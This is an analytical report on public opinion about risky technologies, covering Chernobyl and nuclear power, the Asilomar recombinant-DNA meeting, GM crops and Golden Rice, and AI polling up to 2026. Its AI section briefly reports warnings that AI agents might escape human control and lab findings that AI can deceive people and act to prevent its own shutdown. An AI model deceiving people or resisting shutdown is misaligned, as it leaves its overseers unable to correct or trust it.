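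These reversals suggest that people had objected partly to Moscow's control. Lithuanians accepted the same reactors once their own government ran them and their country earned money from selling the power. Changes to the rods and fuel had made the reactors somewhat safer by then, but they still had no full containment.

### Was ideology to blame, or the lack of accountability?

Valery Legasov, the chemist who had presented the Soviet account in Vienna, later called the accident "the inevitable apotheosis of the economic system", as quoted by IChemE, a society of chemical engineers. He blamed neglect by scientific managers and designers. His remark leaves open whether the system failed because its leaders believed too strongly in technical progress or because nobody could hold them accountable for mistakes.

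In the 1970s Finland bought two Soviet VVER reactors for a plant at Loviisa. The Soviet Union was then building the same model at home without full containment, but Finland's regulators insisted on full containment, and the plant got it, along with Western control equipment. The designers' beliefs about communism had not changed, but Finland could refuse to buy the reactors. The Soviet Union also gave its own larger VVERs containment from around 1980, so the expense was compatible with its ideology.

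Western governments also made grand promises about nuclear power, and they were not always candid. After a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, the British government kept the full inquiry report secret for thirty years. France built its reactors without asking the public. But those reactors followed an American design with containment, and France had many more people outside the nuclear programme who could investigate and complain than the Soviet Union did. Safety seems to depend less on a popular vote than on whether someone independent can examine a design and block it.

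Lack of accountability thus explains the missing safety features better than ideology does. But faith in collective progress gave leaders a reason to build fast and the public a reason to trust them, so before 1986 there was little public pressure for the independent checks the system lacked. The two causes are hard to separate completely, because the Communist Party used its claim to be building a better society to justify having no independent regulator, press or courts.

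### Why support has recovered

American support for nuclear energy has recovered almost to its earlier peak. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* found 61 percent in favour in March 2025, one point below the 2010 record. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* found that about six in ten Americans wanted more plants, up from 43 percent five years earlier. Support was higher among Republicans, at 69 percent, but for the first time Democrats were also in favour on balance, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear power expansion sees bipartisan support in Pew survey* (2025).

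Support for nuclear power in polls depends heavily on the question. Bisconti Research (2026), a firm that also advises on how to build support for nuclear energy, found 77 percent in favour of it as "one of the ways" to provide electricity. When Gallup (2026) asked in March whether the country should put more emphasis on each source of energy, only 46 percent said so of nuclear power, its highest score so far, compared with 66 percent for solar and 55 percent for wind. Many Americans also accept reactors only at a distance. In the same Gallup poll, 53 percent said they would oppose a nuclear plant in their own area, though that is twenty points lower than in 1986.

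Worry about energy seems a likelier cause of the recovery than better knowledge. Americans told Bisconti in 2026 that they felt less well informed about nuclear energy than a year before, yet they were more favourable. Bisconti has found support highest when people are anxious about energy supply. By 2026, data centres were increasing the demand for electricity, and war with Iran had raised the price of petrol, as Pew Research Center (2026) noted. In a survey summarised in the American Nuclear Society's *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support*, 63 percent rated reliable and affordable electricity as extremely important, while 46 percent said the same of solving climate change.

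Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made imported gas expensive and unreliable in Europe, and governments turned back to nuclear power. France had passed a law in 2015 to reduce its dependence on nuclear power, but dropped that goal in 2023 and now plans new reactors. Sweden removed its limits on new plants and in 2025 approved state aid to build them. Belgium repealed its phase-out law the same year, and Italy's cabinet approved a bill to bring nuclear power back despite two referendums against it. Even Belarus, which suffered most from Chernobyl, now has a nuclear plant built by Russia.

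Russian opinion has apparently changed most. Approval of developing nuclear energy rose from 14 percent in 1990 to 78 percent in April 2026, according to TASS's *Number of Russians approving of nuclear energy grows 5.5-fold since 1990* (2026). Approval was highest in regions with nuclear plants, where many people depend on the plants for work. But TASS is a state news agency reporting a state-owned pollster's results, and Russians in 2026 had less freedom to criticise a state industry than Soviet citizens had in 1990. Some of the increase may be due to respondents' caution or a lack of bad news about the industry.

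Support in America may also depend on whether people trust the regulator. In 2025 President Trump issued four executive orders to speed up nuclear construction, and a few weeks later he dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without giving a cause. Lovering warns in *When Power Becomes a Liability* that political control of the regulator could turn the public against nuclear energy just as support for it has returned.

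## Genetic engineering from the laboratory to the farm

Genetic engineering changes an organism's genes directly, often by adding a gene from another species. Biologists learned to do this in the early 1970s by cutting and joining pieces of DNA, a technique called recombinant DNA. Unlike the physicists at Trinity, they publicly warned of a possible danger before they knew whether it was real. The early disputes were about laboratory accidents. When the technique reached farms in the 1990s, people argued as much about who would profit from it as about its dangers.

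### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar meeting

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Other biologists worried that the bacterium might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread cancer. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and other members of a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the experiments that most worried the committee, such as giving bacteria new toxin genes or DNA from animal viruses. The committee had no power to enforce this pause, but researchers seem to have kept to it.

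The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues count 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from other countries and 21 journalists. The organisers invited people who were doing or planning the research, people chosen by the session chairmen, and experts on the hazards. None of these categories covered laboratory technicians or people living near the laboratories.

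The participants did not know how likely the feared accidents were, and they admitted it. In the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the organisers wrote that "this ignorance" was their reason for caution. They agreed that most of the work should resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk and that scientists could relax as they learned more. They set out four levels:

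| Level of risk | Intended for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess and expect to be very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New kinds of organism that seem unlikely to be more harmful than the old | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that makes sprays |
| Moderate | A real chance of an organism that causes disease or disrupts nature | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs inside, weakened bacteria |
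| High | Potentially severe disease or disruption | Air locks, showers on leaving, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, weakened bacteria that have passed rigorous tests |

The weakened bacteria were the most original part of the scheme. Biologists could breed strains that barely survived outside a laboratory, and the participants expected these to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". They still wanted to defer a few experiments, including copying genes from the most dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of an organism that could make something harmful.

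A large majority at the Asilomar Conference voted by show of hands to let most of the research proceed. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of this research, modelled its rules on the Asilomar guidelines, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*.

Ethical and legal concerns were one of the meeting's five subject areas, although people often say that it ignored ethics. But the organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda, and the meeting did not try to settle who would own the technology or gain from it. The summary statement has one sentence on the "serious problems" that might arise from large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture. The organisers made agreement possible in four days by limiting the discussion to accidents, but this left the most contentious questions for later.

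It is fair to object that the scientists were in effect setting the conditions for their own work, even though the conditions were strict. They had also overestimated the danger. Within a few years, specialists in infectious disease had concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not colonise a healthy gut, and the NIH began to relax its rules. The precautions were easy to reverse, whereas an escaped germ might have been impossible to contain.

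### The citizens' panel in Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1976 Harvard University planned to build a laboratory in crowded Cambridge for moderate-risk experiments, which the NIH called P3. Mayor Alfred Vellucci and the city council invited scientists to answer the public's questions at a hearing, as the National Library of Medicine's *Engineering the Genes* recounts. The scientists disagreed sharply with one another. The council halted work at this level, and the city appointed a panel of residents to advise on whether it should go ahead.

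None of the eight panel members worked with recombinant DNA. They included a nurse, a structural engineer and a former city councillor, and Daniel Hayes, a local businessman, was the chair. The panel spent several months studying the subject and questioning scientists from both sides. In January 1977 it recommended that the research proceed in P3 laboratories under the NIH rules, with extra restrictions such as oversight by a city committee. It also wrote that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify exposing the public to a risk unless informed citizens were willing to accept it. The council adopted the conditions in the country's first law on recombinant DNA research.

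Scientists on both sides praised the panel. George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research, told The Harvard Crimson that the panel's members had "exercised sober judgement". The biochemist Matthew Meselson, who supported it, was also impressed.

The Cambridge panel is the best evidence so far that members of the public can understand a technical risk well enough to decide about it. But it is weak evidence that information alone makes people favour a technology. The members accepted the research on conditions they helped write, and they might well have refused if their only choice had been to approve Harvard's plan as it stood. The eight appointed members were also not a representative sample of Cambridge, and they spent months on the question, unlike most residents or someone answering a poll in two minutes.

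The panel's task was also easier in one respect than later decisions about crops. It had to judge whether the organisms would stay in the laboratory, whereas crops have to grow outdoors. By the early 1980s people were already worried about the release of "ice-minus", a bacterium altered to protect plants from frost. When a company tested it on strawberries in California in 1987, vandals pulled up many of the plants.

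### Why Europe resisted modified crops and America largely did not

Farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale in 1996. The main ones were soybeans that survived a weedkiller, and maize and cotton that made an insect-killing protein from a soil bacterium, *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). Farmers saved work or used less insecticide, and companies such as Monsanto sold them the seed and often the weedkiller. Shoppers got food that looked, tasted and cost about the same as before.

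American regulators decided in 1992 that genetically modified (GM) foods needed no special label. By 2013 most American maize and soybeans were genetically modified. Yet in a Rutgers University survey that year, only 43 percent of Americans knew that shops sold food with GM ingredients, and 26 percent thought they had eaten any. Many Americans bought these foods for years without knowing it, so their purchases are weak evidence of acceptance.

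When pollsters did ask, many Americans were suspicious. In 2015 the Pew Research Center reported that 37 percent of American adults thought GM foods were generally safe to eat, compared with 88 percent of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. This 51-point gap was the widest of any issue in the comparison. Two-thirds of the public thought that scientists did not clearly understand the health effects, so many people may not have known how far scientists agreed. The scientists came from every field and most were not food experts, but Neuroscience News' *Confronting 'Yucky' Attitudes About Genetically Engineered Foods* likewise reports that life scientists view the technology much more favourably than laypeople do.

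The scientists had good grounds for thinking the food was safe, since reviews have found no greater danger in eating approved GM crops than in eating conventional ones. However, someone can believe GM maize is safe to eat and still object to Monsanto's control of the seed, and a question about safety does not measure that objection.

The first large shipments of GM soybeans reached Europe in late 1996. That March, the British government had admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people, after years of assuring them that beef was safe. Some of the officials who now told Europeans that modified soybeans were safe had therefore just lost the public's trust, while American regulators had suffered no comparable disgrace.

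Labels, which the European Union (EU) began to require in 1997, gave European shoppers a way to refuse GM food. By 1999 supermarkets were competing to remove GM ingredients. Governments approved no new GM crops from 1998 to 2004, and in 2015 the EU let each member country ban their cultivation. More than half did so for all or part of their territory.

In 2010 the EU's regular opinion survey, Eurobarometer, found that 23 percent of Europeans thought GM food should be encouraged and 61 percent disagreed. Seventy percent called it fundamentally unnatural. About four in ten agreed that it helped people in developing countries, so many Europeans saw a benefit for the poor but did not want the technology encouraged. By 2019 the issue had become less pressing. When Eurobarometer asked people to choose their main worries about food from a list, 27 percent chose GM ingredients, fewer than chose pesticides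 or antibiotics.

The lack of benefit to shoppers, a common explanation for Europe's resistance, probably did make Europeans less tolerant of the risk, but it can't explain the difference from America, where shoppers gained nothing either. A product that did offer shoppers something sold well at first. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes, which was cheaper than the ordinary kind, and customers bought more than a million cans. Sales collapsed despite the lower price after a scare over GM potatoes in 1998, and the shops soon withdrew the purée.

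Labels do not always increase fear. The economists Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk found that after Vermont briefly required them in 2016, opposition to GM food fell by about 19 percent there compared with the rest of the country. Perhaps people feel safer when they can choose, which would fit Starr's distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks. Timing may also matter, since Europe introduced its labels during a collapse of trust, whereas people in Vermont had already been eating GM food for twenty years.

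Europeans have not avoided genetically modified crops as thoroughly as their opinions suggest. The EU imports large quantities of soybeans, most of them genetically modified, to feed farm animals, and it does not require producers to disclose this on meat, milk or egg labels.

### Opponents who say that no benefit could be enough

The idea that people accept more risk for more benefit assumes that they are willing to trade one for the other. In *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) asked whether many opponents of GM food are unwilling to make that trade. They surveyed a sample of Americans that matched the population in gender, age and income, and asked those who opposed genetic modification whether it should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and how small the risks.

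The survey found that 64 percent opposed the technology, and that 71 percent of these opponents, or 45 percent of the whole sample, wanted it banned whatever its risks and benefits. Scott and colleagues called this group "absolute" opponents. Absolute opponents were more easily disgusted than other opponents, both in general and by the thought of eating GM food. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, a later study by the same psychologists, Inbar, Scott and Rozin, covered 1,599 people in the United States, Germany and France. In the version they presented in 2019, absolute opponents made up 53 percent of the American sample, 73 percent of the German and 85 percent of the French.

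There are good reasons to doubt that people meant this literally. If they did, no promise of a better society could win them over. But *No Absolutism Here* (Gray and Schein, 2016) reanalyzed the first study's data and found that perceived harm explained thirty times as much of the variation in "absolute" opponents' moral judgments as disgust did. These opponents had agreed to a statement about tiny risks and enormous benefits, but they may have been unable to set aside their belief that the real risks were large. A respondent who thinks GM food causes cancer may simply want to give the strongest "no" available.

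The evidence about disgust can also be challenged because the questionnaire may have measured a general unease about possible threats instead of revulsion. It asked people how they felt about various unpleasant situations, and either feeling could explain their answers.

Gray and Schein's result does not fully settle the matter either, because perceived harm may follow from dislike, as the research on affect suggests. But absolute opposition is probably less fixed than it sounds. In a talk titled *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral* (2019), Inbar and his co-authors reported that opponents responded specifically to counterarguments that addressed the moral objection. Many of the American absolutists must also have been eating modified ingredients regularly, knowingly or not.

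### Golden Rice and the promise to help the poor

Golden Rice is the best test of whether a benefit for the poor can make a modified crop acceptable. Ordinary white rice contains no beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization estimates that a lack of this vitamin blinds hundreds of thousands of children every year, many of whom die. In 2000 the biologists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced a rice with added genes that let the grain make beta-carotene, which turns it yellow. The companies that held the main patents agreed to let poor farmers grow it and replant the seed without paying a licence fee.

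Golden Rice was meant mainly to help poor consumers, and no company stood to earn much from it, so it lacked two features that people disliked in earlier GM crops. Campaigners opposed it anyway, and in 2013 protesters tore up a trial field in the Philippines. In 2016 more than a hundred Nobel laureates signed a letter urging Greenpeace to end its campaign against the rice.

The Philippine government supported Golden Rice, and its rice research institute, PhilRice, received a permit to grow the crop commercially in July 2021. In October 2022, Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, asked the Supreme Court to stop Golden Rice and Bt eggplant, which resists an insect pest. The court issued a *writ of kalikasan*, a legal remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment, and sent the case to the Court of Appeals. In April 2024, the appeals court revoked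 the permits for both crops, the Philippine Daily Inquirer reported.

The appeals court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects. Taken literally, no new crop could meet that standard, nor could inoculation or a nuclear reactor. The standard also leaves out the harm of going without the rice. The judges' concern about irreversibility was reasonable, since farmers can't easily remove a gene once it has spread to other rice. In August 2024 the court dropped a wider part of its order but kept the ban on the two crops, according to a later Philippine Daily Inquirer report.

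Hundreds of Filipino scientists signed a statement against the decision, according to NAST PHL's *766 more national scientists, academicians and top scientists signed*. In its appeal to the Supreme Court, PhilRice called the rice "a transformative technology" that could benefit impoverished communities. The court had earlier stopped field trials of Bt eggplant, in December 2015, and reversed itself the following year only because the case had become moot, Domingo reported in *SC reverses ruling on Bt 'talong' tests*. In December 2025 the court was still reviewing the rice case, and the ban remained in force, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025).

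Meanwhile, Filipino farmers expanded their planting of GM maize from about 11,000 hectares to 741,000 in the two decades to February 2025. The seed costs roughly twice as much as conventional hybrids, but an economist quoted in ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) found that it raised farm productivity by 30 percent on average. ISAAA promotes agricultural biotechnology and held the event with an industry group, so the figure may be too high, but farmers would be unlikely to keep buying expensive seed if it were unprofitable. Golden Rice, a charitable project, stalled. Maize farmers can see the gain in their own harvests, whereas the main beneficiaries of Golden Rice would be children whose parents might never notice the illness it had prevented.

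Opponents also appealed to equality. SEARICE (2024), a group that works with farming communities, celebrated the ruling as a victory for Filipino farmers and for "food sovereignty", the idea that communities should control how they grow their food. The same argument arose over another GM rice, with added iron and zinc, which the government approved in April 2026. Its developers say it could supply 30 to 50 percent of the iron and zinc that young children and pregnant or breastfeeding women need. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) reports MASIPAG's reply that malnutrition came from poverty, high prices and falling real wages, and that the country needed social and economic measures instead of "techno-fixes". MASIPAG also warned that corporations would own the seeds and trap farmers in debt.

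The warning about corporate seeds applies more to the maize than to the rice, since PhilRice and another non-profit institute developed the iron and zinc variety. MASIPAG is right that higher wages would address the cause of malnutrition more directly. But children who are short of iron now can't wait for wages to rise, and a country can try both. The dispute suggests that the people who care most about equality may not be the readiest to accept a technology meant to increase it. They may doubt that it will, or they may have a different idea of an equal society, one where farmers own their seeds and the poor can afford vegetables.

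Elites in government, science, campaign groups and the courts made the important decisions about Golden Rice, and few families ever had the chance to buy it, so this history does not show that poor Filipinos rejected it. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) summarises a survey of 333 Filipino adults, in which good information and confidence that shops would stock the rice were the strongest predictors of willingness to eat it. The sample was small and respondents could not yet buy the rice in shops, so the survey is only weak evidence that ordinary buyers might accept it.

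### Europe's new rules on gene editing

Newer methods let breeders change a plant's own genes at a chosen spot without leaving behind DNA from an unrelated species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that plants made this way fell under the strict law on GM organisms. Breeders objected that many of these changes also arise naturally, and that in those cases no laboratory test could tell the edited plants from natural ones.

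The EU has now accepted much of this argument. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that could also have occurred naturally or through conventional breeding. Once officials have verified this, the EU will treat them like ordinary plants. Category 2 covers plants with more complex changes. These still need a risk assessment, authorisation and a label, and any member country may ban their cultivation. Plants that contain genes from unrelated species remain under the old law.

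Several provisions address old complaints about who benefits. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or to make insecticides can't qualify for category 1, however small the change. Companies applying for category 1 status must declare any relevant patents they know of. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes a voluntary code of conduct meant to ensure that breeders can license these patents on fair terms. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

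Public opinion offers some support for treating plants engineered with genes from close relatives differently from those with genes from other species. In the 2010 Eurobarometer, 55 percent of Europeans favoured encouraging a disease-resistant apple with a gene from a wild apple, but only 33 percent favoured one with the same benefit and a gene from another species. Many people evidently objected to moving genes between species rather than to laboratory methods as such.

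The regulation took effect in July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028, according to the *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*. Bags of category 1 seed will carry a label, so farmers will know what they are planting. Food made from the crops will not need a label, which will put European shoppers in much the same position as American shoppers in the 1990s.

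## What the public says and does about advanced AI

Few people are unaware of AI in the way that American shoppers were unaware, for years, that they were eating genetically modified food. About half of American adults use chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language, and the companies that build them openly say they want to build something far more capable. Pollsters have therefore been able to ask the public about the risk while the technology is still being built, which nobody could do with the atomic bomb.

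### Concern since 2021

The longest useful series comes from a question about whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In November 2021, 37 percent of Americans were more concerned. By June 2026, 52 percent were, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), which is based on a survey of 3,488 adults. The share who were more excited fell from 18 to 9 percent.

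Nearly all of the increase in concern came between December 2022, when it stood at 38 percent, and August 2023, when it reached 52 percent. It has stayed within two points of that since. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so Americans became more worried in the months when many of them were trying a chatbot for the first time or hearing about people who had. The wording of the question also changed slightly after 2021. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) records that the first version asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". But concern barely moved when the wording changed, so that probably doesn't explain the rise.

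The national figure has been steady since 2023 only because changes in different age groups cancelled out:

| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 47% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 52% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 56% | 59% |

Adults under 30 were the age group least worried about AI in 2023 and are now more worried than people in their fifties. Concern about jobs is a likely reason, since the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs over twenty years rose from 61 percent in 2024 to 73 percent in 2026. Inexperience with AI is unlikely to explain the change, because adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT.

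Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. The recent "cooling" therefore returned opinion to about where it was in 2023. The other series ends with a similar result but has no such dip, perhaps because a person can feel uneasy about AI while judging that it does about as much good as harm. In 2026, 52 percent told Gallup that it did about as much good as harm, and only 9 percent thought it did more good.

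Both series show young adults becoming more negative about AI. Among people aged 18 to 29, the share who see more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026. From 2025 to 2026, the share of this age group who trusted businesses even somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 percent. The two organisations asked different questions, so the shift is unlikely to be an accident of wording.

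### The polls of September 2026

AI was in the news in September 2026 because of warnings that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, might escape human control. Some executives of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Several pollsters ran surveys or published results that month, and they asked different questions.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults conducted from 24 to 28 September by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right. Seventy-six percent of Democrats said "too quickly", compared with 54 percent of Republicans.

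This result is more solid than most. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 adults a very similar question in February, before the warnings, and 63 percent answered "too quickly". Another 16 percent were unsure, whereas the September poll left almost nobody undecided. If the people who were undecided in February had to pick a side in September, they seem to have picked "about right" or "too slowly", because those answers grew. Dropping "don't know" created a majority in the imaginary town with the seawater fuel plant, but here the majority was the same size with or without that option, and the warnings do not seem to have changed it either.

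Opinion is less clear on what to do about the pace. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, though many were also optimistic about scientific advances. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave respondents four options for what AI companies should do. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down, which is consistent with the CBS finding. The poll supports both a campaigner's claim that 77 percent wanted to slow or stop development and a company's reply that fewer than a third wanted even a temporary halt.

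Quinnipiac also found that 38 percent of Americans were very concerned, and another 35 percent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported another poll from that month in which about two-thirds saw a moderate risk of that outcome. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially threaten" is a low bar, and a person who puts the chance at one in a thousand might reasonably be very concerned. The answers don't show how large a chance people would tolerate.

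When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents doing the harm themselves. Most people who fear a disaster seem to expect humans to cause it.

### What happens when the alternatives change

Some of the most quoted polls come from organisations that want a particular policy. These organisations choose which alternatives respondents see, though the results may still be accurate.

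The AI Policy Institute is an American group that studies public opinion on AI and favours government action against extreme risks from it. For AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), it surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, mostly by making them choose between two policies. Three of the questions used the same three policies in different pairs:

| The two policies offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
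|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for the ban was 63 percent or 21 percent, depending on the other options offered. The ban was also temporary, lasting until research proved more powerful systems safe. A headline saying that most voters want to prohibit advanced AI would be misleading for both reasons. The institute sensibly interprets the last row as a rejection of having no rules.

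The answer options favored the institute's own preferred policy, though. Mandatory standards were the moderate option between two extremes, and people who have not thought much about a subject often choose the moderate option. The "no regulation" option put all the responsibility for illegal activity on users, a position few opponents of regulation would want to defend in those words. Support was sometimes lower when the institute asked about single proposals. Fifty-nine percent backed federal national-security testing of the most capable models, and 23 percent opposed it. That is still a large majority, and it is a better guide to the strength of opinion than 78 percent.

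The highest figures came from agree-or-disagree statements. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. People tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them, few would probably oppose an off switch, and neither statement mentioned a downside.

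The institute found that concern rose with age, from 41 percent of voters under 35 to 73 percent of those 65 and over, which conflicts with other polls. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that in the Associated Press poll, people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. The institute used online panels that people choose to join, while the Associated Press poll drew its participants at random from American households. Young people who sign up to answer surveys may not be typical of their age, so the random sample deserves more trust here.

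The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, has campaigned for a pause in developing powerful AI and for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. It polled 2,000 American adults from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Participants first read a description of "superhuman AI", which included some researchers' expectation that machines will go from expert to superhuman level within months or even weeks, along with proponents' promises of enormous benefits and critics' warnings of extreme risks.

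The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 64 percent of adults were "not bought in" on superhuman AI, against 16 percent who were. The 64 percent combines 30 percent who thought nobody should ever develop it with about 34 percent who would allow it once developers had confirmed that they could control it and make it safe. The label "not bought in" therefore hides the second group's conditional acceptance of superhuman AI, whether or not anyone can meet the condition.

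In the same survey, people who knew more about AI were more worried. Seventy-nine percent of the best-informed group considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of the least informed. But part of this connection comes from how the institute measured knowledge. Its test included questions about whether AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, and the institute counted yes as correct. Laboratory tests support those answers, but someone inclined to fear AI would get them right without knowing anything about it.

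Companies and news outlets also ask forced-choice questions. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77 percent of respondents wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, and 23 percent wanted them to develop it quickly even if they made mistakes. Respondents could not choose to have AI developed both quickly and correctly, or not at all.

### An experiment on regulation in seven countries

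A conjoint experiment avoids some of these problems by randomly varying several features of a policy, so the result doesn't depend on any single pairing. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The sample included at least 2,000 adults from each country, matched to the national population by age, gender and education.

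Participants saw pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed at either innovation or safety, put either government or technology firms in charge, and worked at either the national or the international level. Participants chose the proposal they preferred in each pair, then rated both from 1 to 7. They did this for AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, after reading a balanced account of the benefits and risks in each area.

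Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than proposals aimed at innovation. One proposal in each pair had to win, so safety proposals won about 56 percent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 percent. These averages include pairs in which both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. If the computer set each proposal's aim independently, half of the pairs were like that, and about 62 percent of people chose safety when the aims differed. That is a clear preference, but much weaker than the 77 to 23 split in the Axios question.

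The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. On average people preferred government to firms and international to national rules, but this depended on the country:

| Country | Safety over innovation | Who should be in charge | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Strong preference | Government | International |
| Germany | Strong preference | Government | International |
| United States | Strong preference | Government | No clear preference |
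| Brazil | Weaker preference | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Weaker preference | No clear preference | International |
| India | Modest preference | No clear preference | International |
| China | Too small to be statistically certain | Government | National |

The American result on international rules matches a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 registered voters in May, in which 51 percent wanted to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49 percent wanted the United States to act independently. The AI Policy Institute found 55 percent in favour of coordinating with allies and 26 percent against, but its question did not offer acting independently as an alternative.

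People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them personally, preferred safety more strongly. Their left-right political position made no difference. People with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs, whom Lundgren and Tallberg call elites, favoured safety less strongly than everyone else. Most of them presumably have no special influence over AI, so they still belong to the public as defined here, but officials and executives tend to know people like them.

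Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that government policy does not match what citizens want, most of all in the United States, where policy has emphasised innovation and left much to the market. That claim seems right in direction, but every option in the experiment was a form of regulation, and the experiment did not attach specific benefits to "innovation", such as a cure or a pay rise, or any drawback to "safety". People also rated the less popular proposals above the midpoint of the scale. They preferred to put safety first, but many would have accepted the alternative, and a government that ignores such a preference may never lose votes over it.

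### Why some publics are more hopeful

Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States, yet Chinese participants showed the weakest preference for safety over innovation. Perhaps they wanted the state to direct AI and saw that as a way to get more of it. In Europe and America, people who ask for regulation usually want restraint. A pollster who asks only whether AI "requires regulation" can't tell whether people want the state to promote AI or restrain it.

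Several surveys have found that people in parts of Asia are more hopeful about AI than people in the West. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, but only 16 percent of South Koreans were. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in countries such as China and India, which have large AI industries and are still growing richer, value what technology can do for growth. An eight-country study by Kelley and colleagues (2021), summarised by Brauner and colleagues, fits that idea. People in India, Brazil and Nigeria mostly found AI exciting, while Americans, Canadians and Australians were mostly worried.

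Growth cannot be the whole explanation, because South Korea is rich. Brazil is poorer than any Western country in the 2025 survey, yet about half of Brazilians were mainly concerned about AI. South Koreans stood out in Kelley's study for thinking of AI as useful, which suggests that what people have seen the technology do for them may matter more than national income.

News coverage may also influence attitudes to AI in China. A 2019 study there, also summarised by Brauner and colleagues, found that people who followed the media more saw more advantages in AI but did not see more risks, possibly because the government influences what the media say. People with a personal stake in the technology were less affected. Another comparison, of 57 newspaper articles about the program AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol, found that Chinese papers more often presented the program as unthreatening.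 As with Russian opinion on nuclear power, it is hard to know how freely people answered, or how many would still approve if the press were freer.

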